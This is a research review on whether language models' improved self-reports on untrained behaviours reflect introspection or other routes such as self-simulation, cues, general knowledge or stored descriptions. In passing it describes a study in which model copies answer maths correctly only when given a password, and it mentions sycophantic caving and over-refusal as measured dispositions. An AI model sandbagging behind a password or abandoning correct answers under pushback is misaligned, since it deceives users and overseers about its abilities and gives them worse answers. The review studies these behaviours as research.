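# Explanations other than introspection for language models' accurate self-reports on untrained behaviours

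## How self-reports are trained, transferred and scored

A self-report is a language model's answer to a question about its own behaviour, such as whether it takes risks, whether it abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it, or how heavily it weighs price when choosing a flat for someone. Researchers have trained models to give more accurate self-reports, and in some experiments accuracy also improved for behaviours the training didn't cover. The models may have some access to their own workings and have learned to use it, but the same improvement could occur without such access. The difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model's self-reports.

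Accurate self-reports would be useful to developers because asking a model about its behaviour is cheap. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a deployed model may meet, and that tests of long tasks with tools are expensive to build.

### Finding out what a model really does

A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model behaves. One answer rarely reveals it, because a model normally draws each next word at random from probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Researchers therefore run the model many times and count how often each answer appears.

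Blandfort and Pawar test sycophancy by giving a model exam questions from many school and university subjects, pushing back when it answers correctly, and measuring how often it abandons the right answer in each subject. They also ask the model to estimate these rates, then check whether its estimates are higher for the subjects in which it abandons right answers more often.

The measured rates are also noisy. A model that caves 30% of the time will quite often cave only four times in twenty runs, or as many as eight, so even a perfect self-report would miss the measured figure. Blandfort and Pawar simulate this noise to estimate the best score a perfect predictor could reach, which they call the noise ceiling. They drop behaviours that are too noisy or too uniform for any ranking to mean much. Without that step, a low score could mean either that the model lacks self-knowledge or that the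 measurements were too noisy or uniform to detect it.

Some questions are about a single answer rather than a rate. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as "would your output for this prompt be an even or an odd number?" They then gave the model that prompt in a separate conversation, with the randomness turned off, and checked whether the output matched the prediction. They also compared each score with what a model would get by always naming the most common answer. If 80% of a model's outputs are even numbers, always answering "even" would be right 80% of the time and show no self-knowledge.

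It also matters whether a disposition is native, meaning the model had it before the experimenters intervened, or instilled, meaning they added it. Experimenters usually instill a disposition by fine-tuning, which means continuing a finished model's training on a smaller set of prompts paired with desired answers. At each step, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the desired answers slightly more probable. The great advantage of instilled dispositions for research is that experimenters can choose something nobody would guess.

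### One hundred characters with random tastes

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris, Reddy and Morales, 2025) made full use of that advantage. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the design on the open Qwen3 models.

Plunkett and colleagues worked with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They invented 100 scenarios, each pairing a character with one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. The two options in a decision differ on five attributes, such as floor area or natural light. For each character, the researchers assigned every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The sign of the weight indicates whether the character wants more or less of the attribute, and its size indicates how strongly.

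The fine-tuning data contained fifty choices per character. Each example showed the models only the two options and the letter of the one that the hidden weights favour, never the weights themselves. The characters kept the hundred decisions distinct. They also avoided a clash with earlier training, since chat models often learn to deny having preferences. In later runs, the experimenters dropped the characters, had the models choose for themselves, and got similar results.

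To find the favoured option, one first puts every attribute on a common scale from 0 to 1, by subtracting the lowest value it can take and dividing by the width of its range. Otherwise an attribute measured in hundreds would swamp one measured in single digits. One then multiplies each scaled value by its weight and adds up:

U = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + p₄s₄ + p₅s₅

Here the p's are the character's weights and the s's are the option's scaled values. The character chooses the option with the larger U. Scaling the differences between the two options, weighting them, and taking the sign of their sum gives the same choice.

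The attribute values below come from a prompt that offers Jason Bourne two central vacuum systems. The ranges and weights are invented for illustration.

| Attribute | A | B | Range | Scaled difference, A − B | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power (air watts) | 597 | 926 | 400 to 1,000 | −0.55 | −60 | +33 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 55 to 75 | +0.15 | −100 | −15 |
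| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 2 to 7 | +0.40 | +35 | +14 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 20 to 60 | +0.35 | +80 | +28 |
| Filtration (percent) | 97 | 95 | 90 to 100 | +0.20 | −20 | −4 |

The products add up to +56, so the correct answer is A. This Bourne dislikes strong suction, although people usually want it in a vacuum cleaner. If that weight were +60, the total would be −10 and B would be correct. A model that relies on people's usual preferences will get many of these choices wrong, and the report too.

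After the fine-tuning, the experimenters had to find out which weights the models had really picked up, since training can fall short of its target. They let the models choose between new pairs of options and fitted a logistic regression to the choices. This is a statistical model in which the probability of choosing A depends on a weighted sum of the same scaled differences:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄ + b₅d₅))

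The d's are the differences from the fifth column of the table. The fitting procedure finds the b's that best account for the recorded choices. If a model keeps picking the quieter machine even when it is worse on everything else, the b for noise comes out strongly negative. The fitted b's are the learned weights that a self-report has to match.

In the last step, the model reported its weights in a new conversation, where it could not see its earlier choices and infer the weights from them. The prompt had the same form as before, with a character and two options, but the model now had to rate how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. It had to reply with only five numbers.

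Each character therefore has three sets of weights: the ones the experimenters intended, the ones the model acts on and the ones it reports. Atkinson and colleagues compare the first two sets to measure how well the model learned the task, and separately compare the last two to measure how accurately it describes itself. A model can learn the task very well and still describe itself badly.

### The results

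Plunkett and colleagues scored the self-reports with correlations. A correlation, written r, is 1 when two sets of numbers have a perfect rising straight-line relationship and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship. It doesn't depend on overall scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still score 1.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with intended weights | .84 | .87 |
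| Reports with learned weights, before report training | .54 | .50 |
| Reports with learned weights, after report training | .74 | .75 |
| Reports with native weights, before report training | .46 | .40 |
| Reports with native weights, after report training | .71 | .70 |
| Reports by the base models with the instilled weights | .10 | −.01 |

The models learned the characters' tastes well and could describe them moderately well before being trained to describe anything. A correlation of .54 means the reports account for a bit under a third of the variation in the learned weights.

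The last row of the table is a check on guessing. The base models, which had not gone through the preference fine-tuning, answered the same report questions, and their answers bore almost no relation to the instilled weights. General knowledge about Macbeth and flats therefore does not explain the .54 and .50, and what the fine-tuned models reported must have come from the fine-tuning. The check does not show what form that information takes in the network, and much of the later dispute is about this.

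The experimenters then ran a second round of fine-tuning, the report training, on report questions that were each paired with the correct five numbers. They trained on 50 of the characters and tested on the other 50, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. Accuracy rose to .74 and .75, and the 95% interval for the overall gain was .16 to .29. For comparison, the best correlation they knew of between people's reported and actual weights is about .80.

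The models were trained to report the intended weights, although the learned weights would have been more truthful answers. The two differ, plausibly because the models' common sense shifts the learned weights back towards ordinary tastes. If the answer key had used the learned weights, a model might have improved merely by reporting those shifts. The experimenters used the intended weights to rule out this explanation of the gain, which meant training the models on slightly wrong answers about themselves.

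Plunkett and colleagues next tested weights that they had not instilled. They took 100 new characters with new kinds of decisions, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. Each model made 100 choices per character from its own idea of what that character would like, and logistic regression again recovered the weights. Report training on the original 100 characters raised the accuracy of reports about these native weights from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. This improvement on behaviours that the report training did not cover is called transfer, and it shows that the models had learned more than to repeat facts instilled by fine-tuning. Unlike the random instilled weights, however, a native weight such as the one for sugar in cereal is something an outsider might guess, and the experiment lacks some of the controls needed to settle how much this matters.

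### How far transfer goes, and where it starts

Experiments differ in how closely the test resembles the training. The native-weight test used new characters and products, and attribute weights that had not been instilled, but the task was still to put numbers on five attributes. Plunkett and colleagues did not test entirely different kinds of behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on six others, but kept the kinds of question the same. For example, a model might learn to predict the second letter of its continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, then be asked the same question about a list of animals. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The training did not help on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

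*Introspection Adapters* (2026) holds out whole models for testing. The researchers fine-tuned many copies of one model, each with a different known behaviour; one group, for instance, answered mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra parameters that can be attached to any copy, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. They tested the adapter on copies not used to train it, and another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 10.

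Blandfort and Pawar got weaker results with native behaviour. They fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved predictions of the recorded behaviour, but the improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. The fine-tuning also changed the behaviour itself, so the tuned model's reports partly described how it behaved before fine-tuning. Anyone who trains reports on native dispositions therefore has to measure the behaviour again afterwards.

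Without training in self-report, models often report their native dispositions poorly. Blandfort and Pawar tested twelve model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine kinds of behaviour. The average correlation between what the models predicted from a description of the situation and what they did was .04, rising to .24 when they could see the exact test questions. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing too much, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation between the models' answers and the ratings was .09, though it reached .40 for wordiness. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also reports a considerable gap between the values models claim on questionnaires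 and the advice they give users.

Self-reports about choices between options look more accurate. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had GPT-5-mini and other models make choices, such as between two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and name the attribute that had mattered most. A logistic regression fitted to earlier choices predicted about 80% of new ones. The attribute the model named matched the one identified by the regression about 61% of the time. Some mismatches may be due to errors in the regression, since it also only reconstructs what drove a choice.

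Models start at .40 or .46 on cereals and near zero on sycophancy. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the same common sense guides both a model's choices and its reports, which is a plausible reason for the cereal scores. In their tests, all but the smallest model described their choices better than chance before any fine-tuning. Most people want a quiet hotel room, for example, so a model that chooses quiet rooms and reports that it values quiet may be relying only on that fact in both cases. On this view, the starting figures for native weights are weak evidence of self-knowledge, and it is the rise to .70 that needs explaining.

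### Other routes to the same report

Plunkett and colleagues called their second round of fine-tuning "introspection training" only because the prompt includes an instruction to introspect. They state that they did not test whether the models do so. They suggest that the fine-tuning that instilled the weights might also have instilled a disposition to report them, as a side effect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) credit the experiment with strong controls against guessing from the input and repeat the caveat that the reports may draw on stored self-knowledge.

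Introspection here means reporting a state because one is in it, by a route that outsiders lack. Researchers' definitions differ, and some would also count the first route below as introspection.

- The model may work out internally what it would choose and read the answer off that, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation.
- It may pick up cues in the wording of the question that would let any reader guess the right report, a possibility that Singh and colleagues test with predictors that see only the input.
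- It may know how language models in general tend to behave and answer for itself as it would for any of them, which is how Blandfort and Pawar read their own results.
- It may have learned from the report training what a good report usually looks like, and produce one of that form whichever model it is describing.
- The fine-tuning may have stored a description along with the behaviour, so that the model repeats the description without the behaviour playing any part, a case of what Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call causal bypassing.

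## What would make a self-report introspective

Binder and colleagues hold that a language model can get information about itself from its internal states that is not in its training data and cannot be derived from them. Applied to report training, this view implies that the training teaches a model to use those states, and that its reports on other behaviours improve because the same skill applies to them.

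### Training where the answers are known

Plunkett and colleagues describe their experiments as a step towards a proposal by Perez and Long (2023) in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*. Perez and Long wanted to find out whether AI systems have conscious experiences, desires or other states that would matter morally. Researchers mostly learn about such states in people by asking them, but a language model's "I am in pain" is poor evidence because the model has learned from a great deal of text in which people say such things, and its developers may later have rewarded or penalised such statements.

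Perez and Long would therefore start with questions whose answers researchers can check. Some are about abilities, such as how accurate the model is on a topic or whether it can use the internet. Others are about internal processes, such as whether the model looks for wheels when it decides if a picture shows a car. Researchers would need tools for reading the network's internals to check answers about these processes.

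The researchers would train the model on some categories of question and hold out others. Suppose a model learned to report its uncertainty and its task performance, and could also say which text had most influenced an answer. It would have applied a concept to itself that its training on self-reports had not covered. Perez and Long think it would then be reasonable to hope that the model can do the same with "pain" and "desire", where nobody can check the answer.

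They don't claim that such training forces a model to introspect. Some of the questions need little or no introspection, but they hope that enough of them do that a model can't reach the highest possible accuracy without it. This incentive is fairly weak, since a model may improve a good deal by other means and never get near that accuracy. So they would also try to block these other means by removing text about the model and similar models from its training data, and by preventing it from producing many outputs and drawing conclusions about itself from them.

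Perez and Long also propose a comparison model. The first model learns to answer questions such as "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?", and the comparison model learns to answer the same questions without "your". Researchers then ask both models whether they are conscious, for example, and divide the first model's probability of saying yes by the second's. A ratio above 1 would mean that introspective evidence supports the model being conscious. But the first model has also had more practice at making statements about itself, and that alone could change how readily it says yes. Perez and Long want the two sets of questions to match closely in style and vocabulary, which helps but can't remove this difference.

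They are not confident that the method would produce reliable reports. They also worry that the training could create the consciousness it is meant to detect, since some theories hold that a system is conscious partly because it represents its own states.

### From transfer to introspection

Spelled out, the argument from transfer has several steps, and each rival explanation breaks it at a different one.

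1. After report training, a model's reports became more accurate for behaviours that the training did not cover.
2. The wording of the new questions did not give the answers away. (Anyone who explains the gain by wording cues rejects this.)
3. The model could not have got the answers from what it knows about language models in general, or about people. (Anyone who explains the gain by general knowledge rejects this.)
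4. The training taught the model more than what a good report usually looks like. (Anyone who thinks it learned a reporting template rejects this.)
5. So the reports draw on information specific to this model.
6. The information comes from the state or process that produces the behaviour, and not from a description stored alongside it. (Anyone who thinks the model repeats a stored description rejects this.)
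7. Drawing on that process is a way of consulting oneself. (Someone who explains the gain by self-simulation can accept everything up to here and still say that the model merely runs the behaviour and reads off the result.)
8. So the model has learned to consult itself.

Binder and colleagues give a reason to accept the early steps when they discuss models that predict whether they will answer a factual question correctly. Such a model might have learned that it tends to get questions with certain features wrong. Those correlations probably won't hold in a very different set of questions, so if the model still predicts well there, it is probably using something else.

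The strength of this argument depends on how different the new questions are. Plunkett and colleagues kept the form of the report the same in their test on native weights, so a template learned on the first hundred characters would also fit the new ones.

A model is less likely to guess the random instilled weights correctly, and the main dispute about them is over step 6. But Perez and Long's proposal depends on transfer to states that nobody instilled, and steps 2 to 4 are all unresolved for native weights.

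The word "learned" in step 8 is also an assumption. Plunkett and colleagues' models could report their instilled weights moderately well before any report training, so the training may have brought out an existing ability, whatever that ability is.

### Six definitions

Whether to accept step 7 depends partly on what introspection means. People know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while anyone else has to rely on the hungry person's face, words or a physical measurement. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access. A language model has privileged access when it can use information about itself that an equally informed outsider cannot.

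Philosophers disagree about how special introspective access is, even in people. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) contrasts the orthodox view, that a mind is directly present to itself, with the view that people work out their own mental states much as they work out other people's.

Binder and colleagues say that a model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" fails this test because many models could work it out. "I am GPT-4o" probably fails because the training data or the prompt will have contained it. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" could pass or fail. If the training data included many corrections of the model's multiplication, another model could draw the same conclusion from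 them.

Oddly, under this definition a correct report of the instilled weights would not be introspective, however the model arrived at it, because a capable outsider could estimate the weights by regression from the choices in the fine-tuning data. Plunkett and colleagues say they follow Binder and colleagues' usage, but they instead describe accurate information that must come from access to the model's internal operations.

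Under Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. The definition does not require comparison with an outside observer. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini, Google's model, to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They attribute the description to imitation of human writers. They do accept as introspection a case in which a model correctly infers, from text it has just written, how random its output is set to be.

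In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that the lightweight definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the report through the thermometer, but this isn't introspection.

Their own definition requires a process that gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The reason is practical, since asking the model has no advantage over using an outside evaluator who can learn as much by the same method.

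The condition limiting an outsider's computation makes self-simulation hard to classify. To find out whether a model would answer a prompt with an even number, an outsider can run the model on the prompt, which should take about as much computation as asking it for a prediction and is more reliable. If the outsider may do this, self-simulation of a single answer isn't introspection. But Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged access, so they may not mean to allow it. Preference weights are easier to classify, because an outsider needs dozens of choices and a regression to estimate the weights that the model reports in one reply.

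**Lindsey.** Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions:

- *Accuracy:* the description is correct.
- *Grounding:* if the state had been different, the description would have changed with it. A model that calls itself a language model only because its training taught it to is accurate but not grounded.
- *Internality:* the state affects the description without passing through the model's earlier output. A model that notices its own strange replies and infers that someone has tampered with it fails here.
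- *Metacognitive representation:* the model internally registers the state as a state of its own before or while it describes it.

Lindsey explains the last condition with an example in which an experimenter stimulates a model's neurons so that it tends to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes it say "love". The sentence is true, but the model didn't recognise anything about itself before finishing it. Lindsey's experiments, which inject patterns for known concepts into a model's internal activity, offer only indirect evidence that models ever meet this condition.

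**Atkinson and colleagues.** Atkinson and colleagues keep accuracy, which they call faithfulness, and grounding. The process that a report describes must cause the report.

Singh and colleagues require privileged access and second-order computation. In second-order computation, the model forms a representation of one of its own representations and bases the report on it. A language model also relies on its internal states when it judges whether a film review is positive, but nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues compare second-order computation to reflection in programming. A reflective program can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on those descriptions, in addition to using the values as an ordinary program does.

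The table applies each definition to the five rival explanations, on the assumption that the reports are accurate.

| Definition | Self-simulation | Wording cues | General knowledge | Reporting template | Stored description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No, if the same training would give it to another model |
| Comșa and Shanahan | Yes | No | No | No | No |
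| Song and colleagues | Only if the outsider may not run the model | No | No | No | Yes, if outsiders have no equally cheap way to find out |
| Lindsey | No | No | No | No | No |
| Atkinson and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Singh and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |

Some of these entries are inferences from the wording of the definitions. The "yes" for stored descriptions is the most surprising entry. Song and colleagues compare how reliable two processes are and how much computation they take, and don't require the state to cause the report. A model that had stored a list of its weights could report them more accurately, and with less computation, than an outsider could estimate them.

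### What remains once the words are fixed

Suppose researchers had traced every step in a model and found that it predicts its own answers by self-simulation. Binder and colleagues would call this introspection, since they propose self-simulation as a possible mechanism for it. Plunkett and colleagues call it a very limited kind of introspection. Lindsey prefers "self-modeling" or "self-simulation", but grants that calling it introspection is not unreasonable. Singh and colleagues say that it involves privileged access but not second-order computation. They could all agree on every fact about the model, so this part of the dispute is about what "introspection" means.

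Researchers' use of the term "introspection" varies widely. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines it as internal reasoning over the model's own policy, roughly its tendencies to produce one output or another. Lindsey would rather call something close to this self-modelling.

*Missing the Subject* argues on philosophical grounds that introspection requires a persistent subject, that this subject can't be wrong about whether a state is its own or someone else's, and that current models fail both requirements. Part of its argument is that models' self-reports rest on public text that would equally support a judgement about another system. Experiments on privileged access can test that claim, but they can't show whether there is a persistent subject.

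Two factual questions remain under any of these definitions. Does a model have information about itself that an equally informed outsider lacks? And do its reports depend on the process that produces the behaviour?

The two questions can have different answers. A model with a stored description of itself might know something that outsiders don't, but its report could stay the same even if its behaviour changed. If a model instead reads its own past answers and describes them, its report depends on what it did, but anyone else could read the same answers. An experiment that settles one question may therefore leave the other open.

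For Perez and Long's purpose, the dependence on the process matters more. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett argue that training can't store a description for every situation, whereas a report that depends on the state could stay accurate in new ones. Their analogy is a person who has read that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. That person may correctly guess that they are doing this now without noticing themselves do it. A model that answers questions about desire in this way might be right, but its accuracy on the checkable questions would give little reason to think so.

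Whether a model represents its own representations is also a factual question, but the accuracy of its self-reports can't answer it alone. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal state passes a threshold. Such a rule could detect tampering reliably without monitoring the state in their sense. A developer who only wanted to detect tampering could still use it.

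## Running the behaviour internally and reading off the answer

Binder and colleagues suggest that their results may come from self-simulation, in which a model works out its answer internally and then describes it. They tested only behaviour and left the mechanism to later work. If they are right, a model's report can be accurate and depend on its own way of answering even if the model has no general knowledge of its tendencies.

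### Two steps in one pass

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, in what is called a forward pass. Each layer updates long lists of numbers called hidden states. The model turns the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

Binder and colleagues illustrate self-simulation with the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", which a model might continue with "Fuji". If a user instead asks what the second character of the model's continuation would be, the middle layers compute "Fuji" as they would have done anyway, the later layers extract its second letter, and the model outputs only "u".

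The experimenters asked for properties like this because a model could answer "What would your output be?" by ignoring the words around the prompt and responding to the prompt itself. They also ruled out written reasoning, which would let a model write down "Fuji" and read the property off the word, as any reader could.

The model has to reach "Fuji" early enough to leave some layers for the spelling. Other two-step questions, such as which country the author of *Emma* was born in, pose the same problem. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examines such questions with the logit lens, a technique that converts a hidden state from the middle of the network into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. In one network with a recurrent design, the final answer began to gain probability only at layer 6. A model that settles on "Fuji" very late may therefore have no layers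 left to spell it, which would help explain why GPT-4o was still wrong about half the time after training. Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because it is poor at this kind of internal multi-step reasoning.

### Getting the odds right

The training data for these predictions contained only the property of each model's most likely answer, not how likely the alternatives were. The trained models still spread their predictions over the alternatives in roughly the right proportions.

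Suppose a model that has to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it predicts the second letter by self-simulation, it should say "a" as often as it would say either "cat" or "bat":

P("a") = P(cat) + P(bat) = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7

It should output "e" the other 30% of the time. Learning only to name the most likely letter would not explain that.

Binder and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompts held out of training, sampling each prompt 20 times with randomness turned on. They grouped the letters by how often the model actually produced them, then compared the average actual frequency in each group with the average predicted frequency. For Llama 3.1 70B continuing lists of animals, the mean deviation fell from 23.0 percentage points before training to 8.7 after. When they trained a model to predict a different model, the deviation was 21.3. The self-trained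 models' predictions also followed the frequencies of the second and third most likely letters.

This is good evidence that the predictions draw on the process that produces the answers, but not that the model knows its own odds. Someone who rolls a die out of sight and calls out whether it landed odd or even will match the die's frequencies over many rolls, even if they know nothing about probability. A model that forms an animal's name and reads off a letter will match its own frequencies in the same way.

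The result also varies with the property. GPT-4o's calibration advantage held for several properties. Llama's was clear for the first word and the second character, but not for whether its answer would be among certain listed options or fit a description such as "wealth-seeking". This is hard for self-simulation to explain, because the answer to simulate in the listed-options task is a single letter, and checking whether it is one of two given letters seems easier than spelling an animal's name to find the second character.

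### Longer answers

Writing a film review takes a model hundreds of forward passes, each of which depends on the words already written. Self-simulation in one pass should therefore work for the start of an answer but fail for anything that depends on the rest.

Binder and colleagues found failures of this sort. When models had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response, they generally did no better than they would have by always giving the most common answer. The trained GPT-4o could not predict even the third word of its own output.

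The pattern fits simulation but is weak evidence for it, because these tasks could be hard under any explanation. The hard and easy tasks also differ in more than length. A review's first few words often reveal its tone, and the tone may be determined before the model writes any of them, in which case one pass should be enough to report it. A cleaner test would keep the property fixed and vary only its position, asking for the first word, then the second, up to the tenth. If models simulate, their accuracy should fall steeply after the first word or two, and more steeply than that of a predictor based only on what such texts usually contain.

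*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) assumes that language models cannot run themselves internally to find out what they would output. It tests whether they can predict if they will refuse a question, how difficult it will be for them and which associations they will produce. In many cases larger models do no better than smaller ones. It also describes a more basic failure, in which a model replies to the message quoted in the question instead of predicting its response. If Binder and colleagues are right, the paper's assumption is too strong for answers of about a word, but it looks sound for long ones.

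### Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π* introduces Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 questions for testing models that have not been trained to give self-reports. In one task, the model gets a creative-writing prompt and predicts the k-th word of the answer it would give, without writing out its reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B.

These scores are hard to interpret because the main text gives k as 1 to 10, while the appendix lists only 1, 2 and 3. The difference matters because a tenth word would be well beyond what one pass could simulate, while any reader could guess the first words of the many stories that open with "The" or "Once upon a". Before counting 60% as self-knowledge, one would have to compare it with the score for always guessing the most common word at each position.

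Another task concerns decisions that the model reaches only after reasoning. The researchers generated 750 ethical dilemmas with two options each and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. They recorded three pairs of probabilities for options A and B:

- p, the model's average verdict over ten runs with written reasoning
- p*, its immediate verdict
- p′, its prediction, made without reasoning, of the verdict it would reach after reasoning

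They then measured how far p* and p′ each lie from p, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = p_A ln(p_A / q_A) + p_B ln(p_B / q_B)

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions agree and grows as q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under p. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 60% after reasoning, 95% as an immediate verdict and 75% as a prediction. The divergence is then about 0.56 for the immediate verdict and 0.05 for the prediction. For GPT-5.2, the average divergence was much lower for predictions than for immediate verdicts, and *Me, Myself, and π* concludes that models have access to decisions they have not yet reasoned their way to.

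If that is correct, two-step self-simulation can't fully explain the result, because no single pass can contain pages of reasoning. But the wording of the prompts might also explain it. In the invented figures above, the prediction of 75% beats the verdict of 95% only because it is less extreme, and a prompt that made the model less sure of itself would have the same effect. The prompts did differ. The prediction prompt told the model it was about to reason step by step, and asked it to focus on its biases and tendencies as an AI model. The experiment needs a control with the same wording about someone else, such as a careful person who is about to think the dilemma through.

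The researchers also looked inside Qwen3-32B, an open model, as it made these predictions. They used the logit lens and found that the model's immediate verdict and its prediction diverged at layer 60, near the end of the network. At that layer, the last token's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens, was spread more widely when the model was predicting than when it was giving its immediate verdict. Copying this wider pattern into the run for the immediate verdict reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two outputs.

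The wider attention affects the answer but explains only about a quarter of the difference. The prediction prompt was also longer, and attention tends to spread out over longer text. Most importantly, the analysis doesn't show the model producing a verdict and then reporting it, which self-simulation would require.

Introspect-Bench also tests how well models match each other's answers. Averaged over its tasks, models scored higher on themselves than other models did on them (p = .021). The average includes a game of guessing a word from clues, on which nearly every model scored above 90%, and a task of identifying the prompt that produced a given text.

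Self-simulation would produce this advantage, but the advantage could also arise without it. The other models were not trained on the behaviour they had to predict, so they had less information about it. The printed prompts for predicting words and verdicts also address the predictor as "you". If the other models received the same prompts, they were predicting their own behaviour, and the comparison shows only that models agree with themselves more than with each other. The fine-tuned comparison by Binder and colleagues is a fairer test of privileged access because they trained the other model on the target's answers.

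In the last experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 prompts to produce one of 50 arbitrary labels as the first or second word of its answer. They then asked it questions it had never seen in training, such as "What will my first word likely be?" It became better at naming the right label. *Me, Myself, and π* suggests that models may acquire introspective abilities as a by-product of ordinary training.

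The experiment shows that reports can follow a new behaviour without any training on reports. But the model did not have to extract any property, since for first words the correct report was the same label it had learned to produce. The researchers had also restricted its output to the 50 labels. A model that ignored the question and responded to the prompt as usual would have scored well.

### Is it only the original question?

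The same suspicion applies, in a subtler form, to Binder and colleagues' own results. One of their prompts asks for the next country after France, Japan and Portugal. It has no right answer, so models differ. Suppose a trained model has to say what the second character of its response to that prompt would be. Training may have taught it to treat this as "What is the second character of the next country after France, Japan and Portugal?", a two-step question about countries that doesn't refer to the model. It would then match its own answers better than another model does, because it has in effect answered the same question twice.

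Binder and colleagues reply that the model can't just repeat its answer, because the correct output is "o", not "Somalia", and extracting the letter takes a further step. They also point out that untrained models did little or no better than always naming the most common answer, which would be strange if the hypothetical were only a rephrasing.

The first point is correct, but the sceptic already accepts the further step and denies only that it is introspective. The second point is weaker than it looks, because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and the experimenters counted those refusals as wrong. Training may therefore have partly taught the models to stop refusing and treat the hypothetical as an ordinary question.

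I don't think the sceptic and the defender disagree about the computation.

In this explanation, the model forms an answer internally and extracts a property from it. Some philosophers hold that people similarly answer questions about themselves by looking outward. Singh and colleagues mention the view that a person answers "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. In that sense, a model that picks an option to find out whether it would choose the wealth-seeking one has learned something about itself.

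The process the sceptic describes has a practical weakness, because the report is right only if the model answers the same way in the hypothetical as it would in the real situation. If a model behaves differently when it has tools or after a long conversation, a short description of that situation may lead it to simulate the wrong behaviour.

### From one answer to a tendency

Developers mostly want to know about a model's tendencies, which are facts about many answers. A single forward pass can contain some facts of this kind. When a model is about to answer a factual question, it has probabilities for the possible answers, and Binder and colleagues suggest that it could report an 80% probability as "I'm 80% confident". But these probabilities apply to one prompt, and they don't measure how often the model gives in to users across hundreds of different prompts.

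Blandfort and Pawar tested whether skill at self-prediction carries over to describing general tendencies. They repeated the self-prediction training on four newer models, using 30,000 examples for each, and then asked the models about these tendencies.

| Model | Predicting a property of one answer | Always naming the most common answer | Self-reports of tendencies (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 43.2% | .18 → .19 |
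| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 42.6% | .13 → .20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 38.7% | .03 → −.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 38.4% | .02 → .04 |

All four became much better at predicting single answers, but their reports of tendencies hardly changed, as one would expect if the training had taught them to simulate. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a property of one answer is already present in the forward pass that produces the answer, so training only has to connect it to the report. A rate across situations isn't present in any single pass, so training can at most store an association between a kind of situation and a rate.

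Another of their experiments complicates this. They showed models several example questions of one kind and trained them to say how many out of 100 such questions they would answer with "yes". To measure a model's habit of saying "yes", they used such reports to calculate how much more often it would affirm a behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". On new categories of question, the correlation between this reported gap and the gap in Llama's actual answers rose from .46 to at least .74. The models may have stored associations broad enough to cover the new categories. But a forward pass processes all the examples in a prompt, so a model could also form a rough answer to each and then combine them.

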